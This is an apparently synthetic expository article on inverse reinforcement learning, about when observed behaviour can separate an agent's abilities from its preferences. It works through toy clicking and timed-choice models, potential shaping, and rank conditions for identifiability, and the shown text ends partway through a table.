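# Telling ability from preference in observed behaviour: identifiability of reward and capability parameters in inverse reinforcement learning

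## Two explanations of slow or poor performance

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods that use a record of what an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) does to infer what it wants. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action according to how much the agent values it. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its abilities, and an observer who is wrong about those will usually be wrong about what the agent wants too.

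Suppose Anna and Ben are asked to click each target within one second of it appearing on a screen. Both average 1.2 seconds. Anna takes 0.9 seconds to find the target and 0.3 seconds to reach it, which is as fast as she can go. Ben finds the target in 0.3 seconds and could reach it in another 0.3, but he idles for the remaining 0.6 seconds because he does not mind being late. Anna and Ben look the same in a log that records only the average time per click.

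Anna and Ben stop looking the same once conditions change. If the reward for speed increases, Ben speeds up but Anna does not. If a click after one second earns nothing, Ben can meet the deadline with 0.4 seconds to spare, but Anna can meet it only by clicking before she has properly located the target, so she will miss more often. This is the speed–accuracy trade-off, in which an agent of fixed ability makes fewer errors by taking more time. They also need different help. A larger or brighter target would help Anna but do little for Ben, while a bonus for speed would make Ben faster but only put pressure on Anna.

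The same problem arises in designing machines to assist people. Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta (2023), in *Towards machines that understand people*, argue that estimating a person's current state is not enough for cooperation, because the machine must also predict how the person will adapt to its actions. Chandramouli, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior*, want a model of touchscreen typing to predict what happens when the keyboard layout changes and when the user starts to care less about errors. A model that misjudges how much ability and preference each contribute can fit current typing very well and still get either prediction wrong.

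### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of states (where the cursor and target are, how much time has passed), actions (move, wait, click), and the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A reward $r(s,a)$ measures how good each step is for the agent. Researchers often write it as a weighted sum of features, which in the clicking task might be

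$$r = w_{\text{hit}} \cdot \text{hit} \;-\; w_{\text{time}} \cdot \text{seconds} \;-\; w_{\text{effort}} \cdot \text{effort}.$$

The $w$'s are the reward weights. In these terms Ben has a small $w_{\text{time}}$.

A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The value $Q(s,a)$ of an action is the expected sum if the agent takes that action now and follows the best policy afterwards.

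Real people do not choose the best action every time, and a model in which they did would give probability zero to almost any real record. The common repair is to assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, which sets how consistently the agent picks better actions. If two actions differ in value by 1, an agent with $\beta = 1$ picks the better one 73% of the time and an agent with $\beta = 5$ picks it more than 99% of the time.

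Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a policy, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which finds a good policy for a given reward. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced it to machine learning in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to use it to model how humans and animals learn, and to supply a reward for training an artificial agent when nobody can write one by hand. They also found a problem they called degeneracy, in which a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. A less trivial example is potential shaping, which adds to the reward the discounted change in some function of the state and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

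How much this matters depends on the purpose. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. That is enough for copying an expert under the same conditions, but not for Anna and Ben, where the question is how each would respond to a deadline or payoff that neither has met yet.

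Economists had been doing something very similar under another name. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studies Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher could keep the engine in a bus or replace it. Rust took ten years of monthly mileage and replacement records for 104 buses and looked for the costs that would have made Zurcher's decisions optimal. In a footnote, he calls this the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, which is to start from the costs and derive a replacement strategy.

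The bus data include a case similar to that of Anna and Ben. Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses about 57,600 miles sooner than in the 1975 buses, although each replacement cost about a quarter more. Rust concluded that the running costs of the newer buses presumably rose faster with mileage. That may well be right, but only if Zurcher was weighing costs well can it be inferred from his decisions. A manager who overestimated how fast the newer engines wore out could also have replaced them sooner.

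The two traditions later turned out to share a model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both and traces a third, control-theoretic branch back to Rudolf Kalman's work of 1964. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves the equivalence for a standard case. In the economists' version, the agent always picks the best action, but its rewards include random shocks that the observer cannot see. In the machine-learning version, the agent gets a bonus for randomness. When the scales of the shocks and the bonus match, both versions lead to the same Boltzmann formula and assign the same probability to every record of states and actions, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two.

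A third way to read the randomness is as error in the agent's optimisation. Rawat and Rust interpret a closely related formula this way, one that Ramachandran and Amir used when they brought Bayesian statistics to the problem. On that reading, a low $\beta$ is a limit on ability, while on the economists' reading it reflects tastes that the observer did not record. So the most common choice rule in the field already fails to separate ability clearly from preference, even before limits on perception or movement are added to the model.

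### Where wants and limits enter the model

Classical inverse reinforcement learning treats ability as known. Ramachandran and Amir define the task as learning the reward "given the dynamics of the system and the behaviour of an expert", and the dynamics include what the agent's body can and cannot do. An observer who assumed that Anna has normal perception could therefore explain her lateness only by her reward, and would conclude that she does not care about time.

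Treating ability as an unknown in the model requires an assumption about how limited agents behave. Most work on this question assumes computational rationality, meaning that the agent behaves as well as its limits allow, judged by its own rewards. *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) states this as an optimisation problem with three inputs: a bounded agent, the environment to which it has adapted, and a utility function. The bounded agent is a machine with a set of possible observations, a set of possible actions and a set of programs it can run. The solution is the program that earns the most utility when that machine runs it in that environment. The bounds can be limits on memory, noise in perception or movement, or the time that basic operations take. The optimisation is the theorist's tool, and using it does not require assuming that the agent carries it out in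 its head.

Lewis and colleagues chose this new name because Herbert Simon's older term, "bounded rationality", had come to suggest a rejection of optimality altogether.

In the clicking task, each kind of parameter has its own place:

- **Reward weights** enter the objective, the sum that the agent tries to make large.
- **Perceptual limits** enter the observations. The agent does not see the state $s$ itself. It receives an observation $o$ that may be blurred or late, which makes the task a *partially observable* Markov decision process.
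- **Motor limits** enter the transitions, meaning what happens after the agent has decided. The hand lands somewhere near the intended point, and it takes time to get there.

Numbers of the last two kinds are capability parameters. They describe limits on the agent that hold whatever it wants. If $\theta$ stands for all of them and $w$ for the reward weights, the predicted policy is

$$\pi^*_{w,\theta} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_\theta} \; E_{\pi,\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot f(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

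where $f$ lists the features and $\Pi_\theta$ is the set of policies open to an agent with those limits.

The policy on the left has both subscripts, so the observed behaviour reflects ability and preference together. A person with an unsteady hand will slow down near the target if a miss is costly, but so will a person with a steady hand who hates missing. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016) describes the same dependence, in which the bounds determine which policies are possible and the resulting policy depends on the parameters of both the environment and the reward.

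A simple case shows the mixing in numbers. Lewis and colleagues mention signal detection theory, the standard account of how people detect faint stimuli, as an early relative of their framework. Say that a faint target is present on half the trials, and that the person should click only if it is there. The eye delivers a noisy signal that averages 1 when the target is present and 0 when it is absent, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $R$ be the loss from a false click divided by the loss from a missed target. The best policy is to click whenever the signal exceeds

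$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \sigma^2 \ln R.$$

The threshold depends on both the noise $\sigma$, which is a capability parameter, and $R$, which represents preference. Someone with $\sigma = 1$ who minds false clicks four times as much as misses should set the threshold at 1.89, and so should someone with $\sigma = 2$ who minds false clicks only 1.41 times as much as misses.

Their records would still differ. With the threshold at 1.89, the sharp-eyed person clicks on about 3% of the empty trials and the other person on about 17%. Reward weights affect behaviour only through the policy that the agent adopts, whereas capability parameters also affect it directly, through the noise and delay that remain under any policy. This difference is the main hope for telling the two apart, but it disappears if the observer records too little.

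Computational rationality is a strong assumption, and it has drawbacks. In an editorial on work of this kind, Howes, Lewis and Singh treat a failed prediction as an opportunity to revise the theory of the agent's bounds. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but revising the rewards could often fix the same misfit, and the principle of optimality does not determine which to change.

An agent's limits can also change. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* points out that theories of this family typically treat those limits as fixed, whereas people can give up reward now to improve their perception for later. A beginner who looks at each target for a long time may be practising, in which case they are slow partly from inability and partly by choice. Rawat and Rust add that relatively little work has yet been done on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational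 agents, or on whether poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from false beliefs.

### What unlimited data could settle

Whether a record of behaviour can separate ability from preference depends on both the amount of data and the kind of data. Three terms distinguish these two factors.

A parameter is *identifiable* if, under the assumed model, no two values of it predict exactly the same data, so unlimited data of the given kind would fix it uniquely. It is *partially identifiable* if unlimited data would narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. It is *practically non-identifiable* if unlimited data would fix it uniquely but realistic amounts leave a wide range of possible values.

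A toy version of the clicking task gives an example of each. Let $d$ be the shortest time in which a person can see the target and click on it, and let $x$ be any further delay. The experimenter pays $v$ for each second saved, so the delay costs the person $vx$. Against this the person likes an unhurried pace, which is worth $c \ln x$ to them. The best delay is the one at which an extra moment of ease is worth exactly what it costs, $c/x = v$, so $x = c/v$ and the average time per click is

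$$T = d + \frac{c}{v}.$$

The parameter $d$ represents ability and $c$ represents preference. At $v = 1$, Ben ($d = 0.6$, $c = 0.6$) and Anna ($d = 1.2$, $c$ close to zero) both take 1.2 seconds.

If the experimenter runs the task at both $v = 1$ and $v = 2$, both parameters are identifiable. At $v = 2$, Ben's average falls to 0.9 seconds and Anna's stays at 1.2. The averages at the two payoffs, $T_1$ and $T_2$, give two equations in two unknowns, with the solution $c = 2(T_1 - T_2)$ and $d = 2T_2 - T_1$. These formulas give the correct values for both people.

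With the single payoff $v = 1$, the parameters are only partially identifiable. Even a million clicks would establish only that $d + c = 1.2$, so $d$ could lie anywhere from 0 to 1.2 seconds. The bus study had the same problem. Rust split the running cost of an engine into routine maintenance plus the chance of a breakdown times the resulting loss, including Zurcher's own view of the customer goodwill lost. Rust had no records of maintenance spending or breakdowns, so he could estimate only the total. Zurcher would have made the same replacements if breakdowns were frequent and he minded each one a little, or if they were rare and he minded each one a great deal.

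Practical non-identifiability arises if the two payoffs are 1 and 1.02. The equations still have exactly one solution, but Ben's average changes by only 12 milliseconds between the conditions. If individual click times have a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, 100 clicks in each condition leave a standard error of about 1.4 seconds on $c$, which is too large to distinguish Ben's value from Anna's. Reducing it to 0.1 seconds would take about 21,000 clicks in each condition. With payoffs of 1 and 2, 100 clicks in each condition are enough to bring the error below 0.1 seconds.

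The definition covers identifiability only "under the assumed model", so the estimates can be wrong if that model is wrong. Suppose Ben's delay actually shrinks with the square root of the payoff, so that doubling $v$ brings his average down to 1.02 seconds instead of 0.9. The two equations still have a unique solution, $d = 0.85$ and $c = 0.35$, and more data make these estimates more precise. But they attribute to Ben's eyes and hands a quarter of a second of delay that his indifference caused.

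## What behaviour shows about reward when the agent's limits are known

Suppose an experimenter has measured how quickly a person sees and how steadily they move, so the observer knows the transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$. If the observer also knows the discount factor $\gamma$ and the inverse temperature $\beta$, the reward is the only unknown. Even unlimited data do not determine it completely, and whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the observer wants to use the inferred reward.

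### An agent that never makes mistakes

An agent's reward is hardest to infer when the agent is optimal. Any constant reward, including zero, fits whatever the agent does. Ruling out constant rewards hardly helps, because the agent's behaviour is also optimal under a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for every other action, which gives it the maximum at every step. Multiplying a reward that fits by any positive number gives another that fits, so the observer cannot tell a person who cares enormously about hitting targets from one who barely cares.

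Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the full set of rewards that share the same optimal actions. To construct one of these rewards, we can assign each state $s$ any value $\psi(s)$. The reward for each optimal action must then make $r(s,a) + \gamma E[\psi(s')]$ equal to $\psi(s)$, while the reward for every other action can be anything that makes this sum smaller than $\psi(s)$. An observer of a perfect agent therefore gets an equation for each action the agent takes but only an inequality for each action it avoids, which shows that the avoided action is worse but not by how much.

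### What mistakes add

How often an agent makes mistakes shows how much better one action is than another. If a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta = 1$ picks one of two actions 80% of the time, the values of the two actions differ by $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. If it picks that action 99% of the time, they differ by 4.6. Rescaling the reward would change these percentages, so they determine the reward's scale if $\beta$ is known.

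Getting from values to rewards takes one more step. The logarithm of the Boltzmann formula is

$$\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad V(s) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')},$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, so $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma E[V(s')|s,a]$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

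$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma E[V(s')\,|\,s,a].$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any assignment of numbers $V$ to the states, the formula gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has $V$ as its values. The observed behaviour determines the first term on the right of the formula but not $V$.

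Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, leaving $n$ degrees of freedom in the rewards. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves has 400 rewards and 300 independent probabilities, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom.

The formula changes the model slightly, because an agent that plans with this $V$ gives itself a bonus for randomness at every future step, as in the machine-learning version of the model. Skalse and Abate call this a maximal causal entropy policy and reserve "Boltzmann-rational" for an agent that plans as if it will choose perfectly after the current step. For that agent, $V(s')$ in the last term becomes $V(s') + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \max_{a'}\pi(a'|s')$. The added term depends only on the observed policy, so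 it shifts the rewards by a known amount and still leaves one free number per state. The examples below use the formula as written.

### Two people with the same record

Someone waiting between targets has their hand either on the mouse or in their lap. When the hand is on the mouse, they can keep hold or let go. When it is in their lap, they can rest or pick the mouse up. Every movement succeeds, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. In a long record, they let go on 20% of the steps when they are holding the mouse, and pick it up on 50% of the steps when they are not.

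Carla's and Dev's rewards both fit this record. Carla's comes from setting $V$ to 0 in both states, and Dev's comes from setting it to 2 when the hand is on the mouse and 0 when it is in the lap.

| | Keep hold | Let go | Rest | Pick up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Dev | −0.02 | 0.39 | −0.69 | −2.49 |

For example, Dev's reward for letting go is $\log 0.2 + 2 - 0.9 \times 0 = 0.39$. Carla dislikes letting go, while Dev likes it but dislikes picking the mouse up again so much that he usually keeps hold. No one could tell from the record, however long, whether Carla or Dev produced it.

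Carla's reward is just the logarithm of the choice probabilities. It describes someone who values every future equally, so only the present step matters. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

### Potential shaping

The difference between Carla and Dev is an example of potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and add

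$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run the additions cancel in pairs. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, the second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on, until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards, so it cannot affect any choice.

Dev's reward is Carla's plus a shaping term whose potential is −2 when the hand is on the mouse and 0 when it is in the lap. If both start with a hand on the mouse and take the same actions, Dev's total is 2 higher than Carla's, whatever those actions are.

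A second ambiguity appears if the reward can depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself. Suppose every click hits with probability 0.8. One person values a hit at 1 and a miss at 0. Another values a hit at 0.5 and a miss at 2. A click is worth 0.8 on average to both, so they click equally often. Skalse and Abate call this redistribution over next states, since it moves reward between the outcomes of an action without changing the average. They prove that potential shaping and redistribution together account for all the ambiguity for Boltzmann-rational agents and for maximal causal entropy agents.

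### Adding a second condition

Carla and Dev stop behaving alike if the experimenter announces that the next move is the last. Each then chooses by immediate reward alone, as if the discount factor were zero. Carla still lets go 20% of the time, but Dev now lets go 60%.

The observer can infer rewards from these percentages. Let $D$ be the value of having a hand on the mouse minus the value of having it in the lap. The reward formula implies that the log-odds of letting go rise by $0.9D$ when the future disappears. Dev's log-odds rise from −1.39 to 0.41, an increase of 1.80, so $D = 2$. Carla's do not change, so $D = 0$. Once the observer knows $D$, the formula gives every reward up to a constant added to all of them.

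The resting state gives another equation for $D$. On the last move Dev picks the mouse up only 14% of the time instead of 50%, which again gives $D = 2$. If the two values had differed, no single reward could have explained both conditions, and the observer would know that some assumption was wrong.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. The observer sees behaviour under two conditions that share a reward but differ in discount factor or in transition probabilities. If the conditions are different enough, either no reward fits both or exactly one does, up to an added constant. No experiment on behaviour alone can determine that constant, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes a choice. The theorem also applies to two people if they have the same reward.

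Cao and colleagues express "different enough" as a property of all possible value functions, which is awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. Each condition has its own version of the reward formula, with its own unknown $V$. Setting the two versions equal eliminates the reward and leaves one linear equation for every state and action, with $2n$ unknown values. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

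$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

Here $T^1_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in condition 1, $T^2_a$ is the same for condition 2, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The rank is the number of independent equations, which is one less than the number of unknowns because of the constant. For the mouse example, the matrix is 4 × 4 and has rank 3, as required.

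The observer can run this check before collecting any data, since it involves only the transition probabilities and the discount factors. Rolland and colleagues ran it on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was $2 \times 18 - 1 = 35$ every time. They also tried a 100-square grid in which moves go astray with a set probability. Observing the agent at probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 was enough to identify the reward, as was observing it under different discount factors with the probability fixed.

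An experimenter cannot set a person's discount factor directly, but giving a session a 10% chance of ending after each step has the same effect as multiplying that factor by 0.9.

### What counts as different enough

Random environments pass the test easily, but real tasks have structure that can make them fail it.

The hardest obstacle to remove is an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes by its own rules whatever the agent does. For example, a person may love sunshine, but if nothing they do affects the weather, this love adds the same expected reward to every policy and never shows in their choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that with such a variable no number of conditions identifies the full reward, even if the variable behaves differently in each condition. The clock can also be exogenous in a timed task. If a session lasts ten minutes regardless of how fast the person clicks,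 their behaviour cannot show how much they dislike sitting through it.

Changing only the discount factor also requires that the agent's actions differ enough in where they lead. If each action always leads from a given state to the same next state, we can check this by drawing a line between two states whenever some state offers a choice between them as the next state. Two discount factors are enough if and only if the lines connect all the states, directly or through others. Many laboratory tasks fail this test. For example, if each trial begins at the same start screen, offers a choice between left and right, and then returns to the start screen, a line connects left and right but no line connects either to the start screen. The person would make the same choices whether they enjoyed the start screen or hated it.

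Two conditions can also pass the test but differ too little to be useful, like the payoffs of 1 and 1.02 in the toy clicking task. The equations then have a unique solution, but small errors in the estimated policy can change it greatly. Cao and colleagues suggest measuring this sensitivity by the ratio of the system's largest singular value to its second smallest. Singular values measure how strongly the equations respond to changes in the unknowns in different directions. The smallest is skipped because it is always zero, again because of the constant.

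A tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can make a deficient matrix appear to have the required rank. Rolland and colleagues give a margin of safety for this. If each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix must exceed $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}$ times the larger discount factor. With four actions ($k = 4$) and a discount factor of 0.9, that threshold is about $2.5\,\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ takes roughly four times as many observations of each transition.

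### Tasks with a fixed end

One condition can sometimes replace two if the agent can foresee the end of the task. Dev usually lets go of the mouse 20% of the time, but this rises to 29% with two moves left and 60% on his last move. Carla lets go 20% of the time throughout. A record that includes the final moves therefore distinguishes them without any change of instructions.

Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that this works for a class of deterministic tasks, in which each action has a certain outcome. The reward must stay the same from step to step, and nothing that happens after the end can matter to the agent. Cao and colleagues extend the result to uncertain outcomes and to any known final reward. In the deterministic case, two conditions on the layout of the task are each sufficient:

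- The agent can stay in its starting state for a step, and can reach every state within $d$ steps. A task of $d+1$ steps is then long enough.
- The agent can return to its starting state by two loops whose lengths have no common factor, such as 2 and 3, and can reach every state within $d$ steps. A task of $d$ steps plus the product of the two lengths is then long enough.

The mouse task meets the first condition with $d = 1$, so two moves suffice.

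The condition on loops rules out tasks that force the agent through groups of states in a fixed cycle. For example, the agent might always alternate between two groups, as in the trials that return to a start screen. Adding $c$ to every reward in the first group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every reward in the second does not affect the agent's choices, because each gain cancels against the discounted loss that follows. Since the agent cannot stop alternating, its behaviour cannot reveal $c$.

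This method needs many sessions because each one ends only once. It also assumes that nothing after the session matters to the person. If Dev has to pick the mouse up for another task as soon as the session ends, he may keep hold of it on the last move, and the observer would mistake him for someone more like Carla.

### Rewards built from known features

The results so far let the reward of every state and action vary freely. Most applied work instead uses a weighted sum of features, $r = w \cdot f(s,a)$, so the observer only has to find the weights. $V$ can then no longer be chosen freely at each state, because most choices produce a reward that no weights can match.

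Two sets of weights $w$ and $w'$ predict the same behaviour only if the difference between their rewards is itself potential shaping, averaged over next states:

$$(w'-w)\cdot f(s,a) = \gamma E[\Phi(s')\,|\,s,a] - \Phi(s).$$

So the weights are identifiable, even from a single condition, unless some combination of the features acts as potential shaping.

That can happen with ordinary features. Take a version of the clicking task in which the target stays on the screen until the person hits it, and the hit ends the trial. The features are hits and time steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$. One person values a hit at 10 and does not mind time passing. If they hit on step $N$, their total is $10 \times 0.9^{N-1}$. Another values a hit at only 1 but loses 1 for every step, so their total is $10 \times 0.9^{N-1} - 10$. The totals differ by 10 whenever the hit comes, and also if it never comes, so the two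 people behave identically. The observer can recover only the value of a hit plus nine times the loss per step, which is 10 for both people. Even knowing exactly what a person's eyes and hands can do, the observer cannot tell whether that person is keen to hit the target or impatient. If a missed click also ended the trial, the difference would no longer be constant and the observer could recover both weights.

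Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general way to find such combinations. Their loss measures how badly a given set of weights fits the agent's behaviour. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of this loss, describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in each direction. Its kernel is the set of directions with no curvature. They prove that moving the weights in a direction leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged exactly when that direction is in the kernel. These are also the directions that amount to potential shaping, apart from changes to the reward in situations the agent never reaches.

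The Hessian is built from what Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call each feature's advantage, which is how much an action raises the feature's expected future total above the average for the state. The Hessian adds up the products of these advantages over the course of the task. A combination of features therefore has zero curvature if its expected future total never depends on what the agent does. In the clicking example, lowering the weight on hits by 9 and raising the penalty for time by 1 gives such a combination.

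The kernel is the same whatever the true weights are, so a researcher can guess some weights, simulate the task and look for flat directions before testing anyone. Nearly flat directions also matter because they are practically non-identifiable. In a deterministic task with a correct model, a direction with a hundredth of the curvature needs a hundred times as many records for the same precision. The theorem covers tasks with a fixed number of steps.

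Features can make the reward identifiable even when the state includes an exogenous variable. Rolland and colleagues studied a 400-state model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts up and down by chance. With no restriction on the reward, observing the firm under two levels of volatility gave a matrix of rank 552, far below the 799 required. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three features (sales, existing capital stock and new investment), the corresponding matrix had rank 803, the maximum possible, and they recovered the weights exactly, with no undetermined constant.

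This precision comes from the list of features as much as from the data. If the observer leaves out something the agent cares about, the weights will still be unique but wrong.

### Which uses the ambiguity spoils

An observer may not need to know the exact reward. Skalse and Abate make this precise by grouping rewards in two ways. The first groups rewards that would produce the same data, so even unlimited data can only narrow the reward down to a group. The second groups rewards that give the same result when used for some purpose, such as computing the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if every group of the first kind fits entirely inside a group of the second kind, because the observer then gets the same result from any reward in the group that the data identify.

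Acting on the agent's behalf in the same environment passes this test. For Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy agents, all the rewards that fit the data rank every policy in the same order. A machine that took over the mouse for Dev could therefore use Carla's reward and serve him just as well, and it could also choose correctly between two imperfect plans. If data from a perfectly optimal agent show every action that is tied for best, they determine which policies are optimal, but they do not determine how the other policies rank except in the most trivial tasks.

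The observer can also predict how the person will respond to a known change in payoffs, so long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. If two rewards differ by potential shaping, they still differ by the same shaping after the experimenter adds the same bonus to both. But the observer needs to know what the bonus is worth to the person on the same scale as the other rewards.

Economists often want predictions of this sort. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data could not show directly what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other taxes. This is a favourable case to the extent that a tax only changes what a purchase costs. But they also computed a new equilibrium for the whole car market, which depends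 more heavily on the estimated preferences being accurate.

A change in the discount factor fails the test, as Dev's last move showed, and so does a change in the dynamics. Suppose the experimenter straps the mouse to the person's hand, so the person no longer has to pick it up again after letting go for a moment. Carla's reward predicts that the person will let go 20% of the time, while Dev's predicts 60%.

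Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, and the other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right. Another gives 2 for each of the two diagonal squares on the right and −1 for the square between them. Under both rewards, the squares on the left have the same values with opposite signs. Trying to move right then earns an average of 1 under either reward, and no behaviour on the slippery grid can distinguish them. If the agent instead always landed exactly where it intended, it would go right under the first reward and left under the second.

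They also prove that this can happen however small the change in dynamics is. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where a larger distance means a greater worst-case loss from acting on the wrong one. For any behaviour observed under the old dynamics, some pairs of rewards that fit it are at a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, under the new dynamics.

This result concerns what can be guaranteed when any reward is possible, including rewards that are higher for missing the middle square than for hitting it. A sensible list of features would exclude most of these. Observing the agent in several environments also helps, and may be enough for correct predictions in a new one even where the reward stays unidentifiable. Rolland and colleagues show that two observed environments support correct predictions in a third exactly when observing the agent in the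 third would not further narrow the set of possible rewards. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, which removes the kind of ambiguity in the slippery grid.

In one test, an agent crosses a grid while a wind of varying direction pushes it around. The agent's actions do not affect the wind, so the full reward cannot be identified. Observing more than four agents under different wind patterns added no information, and the recovered reward gave the right policy under a pattern that none of the observed agents had faced. Similarly, observing the investing firm at volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 was enough to predict its decisions at 0.6, even without the three features.

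The same issue arises for anyone who wants to help a person with limited abilities, because much of that help involves changing the dynamics. Suppose a larger target raises the accuracy of the two people described earlier from 80% to 95%. A click, which was worth 0.8 to each of them, would now be worth 0.95 to the person who values only hits and 0.575 to the one who prefers misses. The first would click more readily than before and the second less readily, and nobody could have predicted this difference from the original record.

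## What is lost when the limits are unknown as well

An observer who has not measured how fast a person sees or moves must infer both these limits and the reward from the same record of behaviour. A model of a single timed choice, simple enough to solve by hand, shows when this is possible.

### A timed choice with two unknowns

Suppose a blurred target appears on the left or right of a screen. A person looks for $t$ seconds, then says which side it is on, and is wrong with probability $\tfrac12 e^{-kt}$. The capability parameter $k$ is the person's perceptual speed. Someone who answers immediately is guessing and is wrong half the time. After one second of looking, the error rate is 7% if $k = 2$ and 18% if $k = 1$.

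The person values a correct answer at $w$ and pays $c$ for each second, so looking for $t$ seconds is worth

$$w\left(1 - \tfrac12 e^{-kt}\right) - ct.$$

The best moment to stop is when another instant of looking gains exactly what it costs, so that $\tfrac12 wk\,e^{-kt} = c$. If we write $\rho$ for $w/c$, the best time and the resulting error rate are

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(k\rho/2)}{k}, \qquad E = \frac{1}{k\rho}.$$

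Here $\rho$ represents preference, measured as the number of seconds that a correct answer is worth to the person. If $k\rho$ is below 2, looking is never worth the time and the person should guess. Doubling both $w$ and $c$ does not change the person's behaviour, so the observer can learn at most their ratio.

Ella has $k = 2$ and $\rho = 5$. Finn has $k = 1$ and $\rho = 4.47$. Both look for 0.805 seconds, so a log of times cannot separate them, but Ella errs 10% of the time and Finn 22%. With both measurements the observer can solve for both unknowns:

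$$k = \frac{\ln(1/2E)}{t}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{kE}.$$

Looking time alone does not reliably show even which of two people has the greater ability. A person with Ella's $\rho$ of 5 but a perceptual speed of only 0.71 also looks for 0.805 seconds. They would need much longer to see as well as Ella does, but extra time helps them so little that they stop early. The error rate alone is no better a guide, since a rate of 10% implies only that $k\rho = 10$.

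The estimate of $k$ comes from the error curve, so it holds however Ella chose her looking time. The estimate of $\rho$ also assumes that she chose the best time. If she stops after 0.805 seconds out of habit, the estimate $k = 2$ is still right, but $\rho = 5$ is meaningless.

### Adding a motor delay

After looking, the person still has to press a key, which takes $m$ seconds. This delay costs the same however long they look, so it does not change the best looking time. But the clock now records the total,

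$$T = m + \frac{\ln(k\rho/2)}{k}, \qquad E = \frac{1}{k\rho},$$

which leaves three unknowns and two measurements. If Ella's delay is 0.2 seconds, her record shows a total of 1.005 seconds and 10% errors. Every row of this table fits it.

| Perceptual speed $k$ | Preference $\rho$ | Motor delay $m$ | Looking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 6.24 | 0 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.805 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.602 | 0.402 |
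| 16 | 0.625 | 0.904 | 0.101 |

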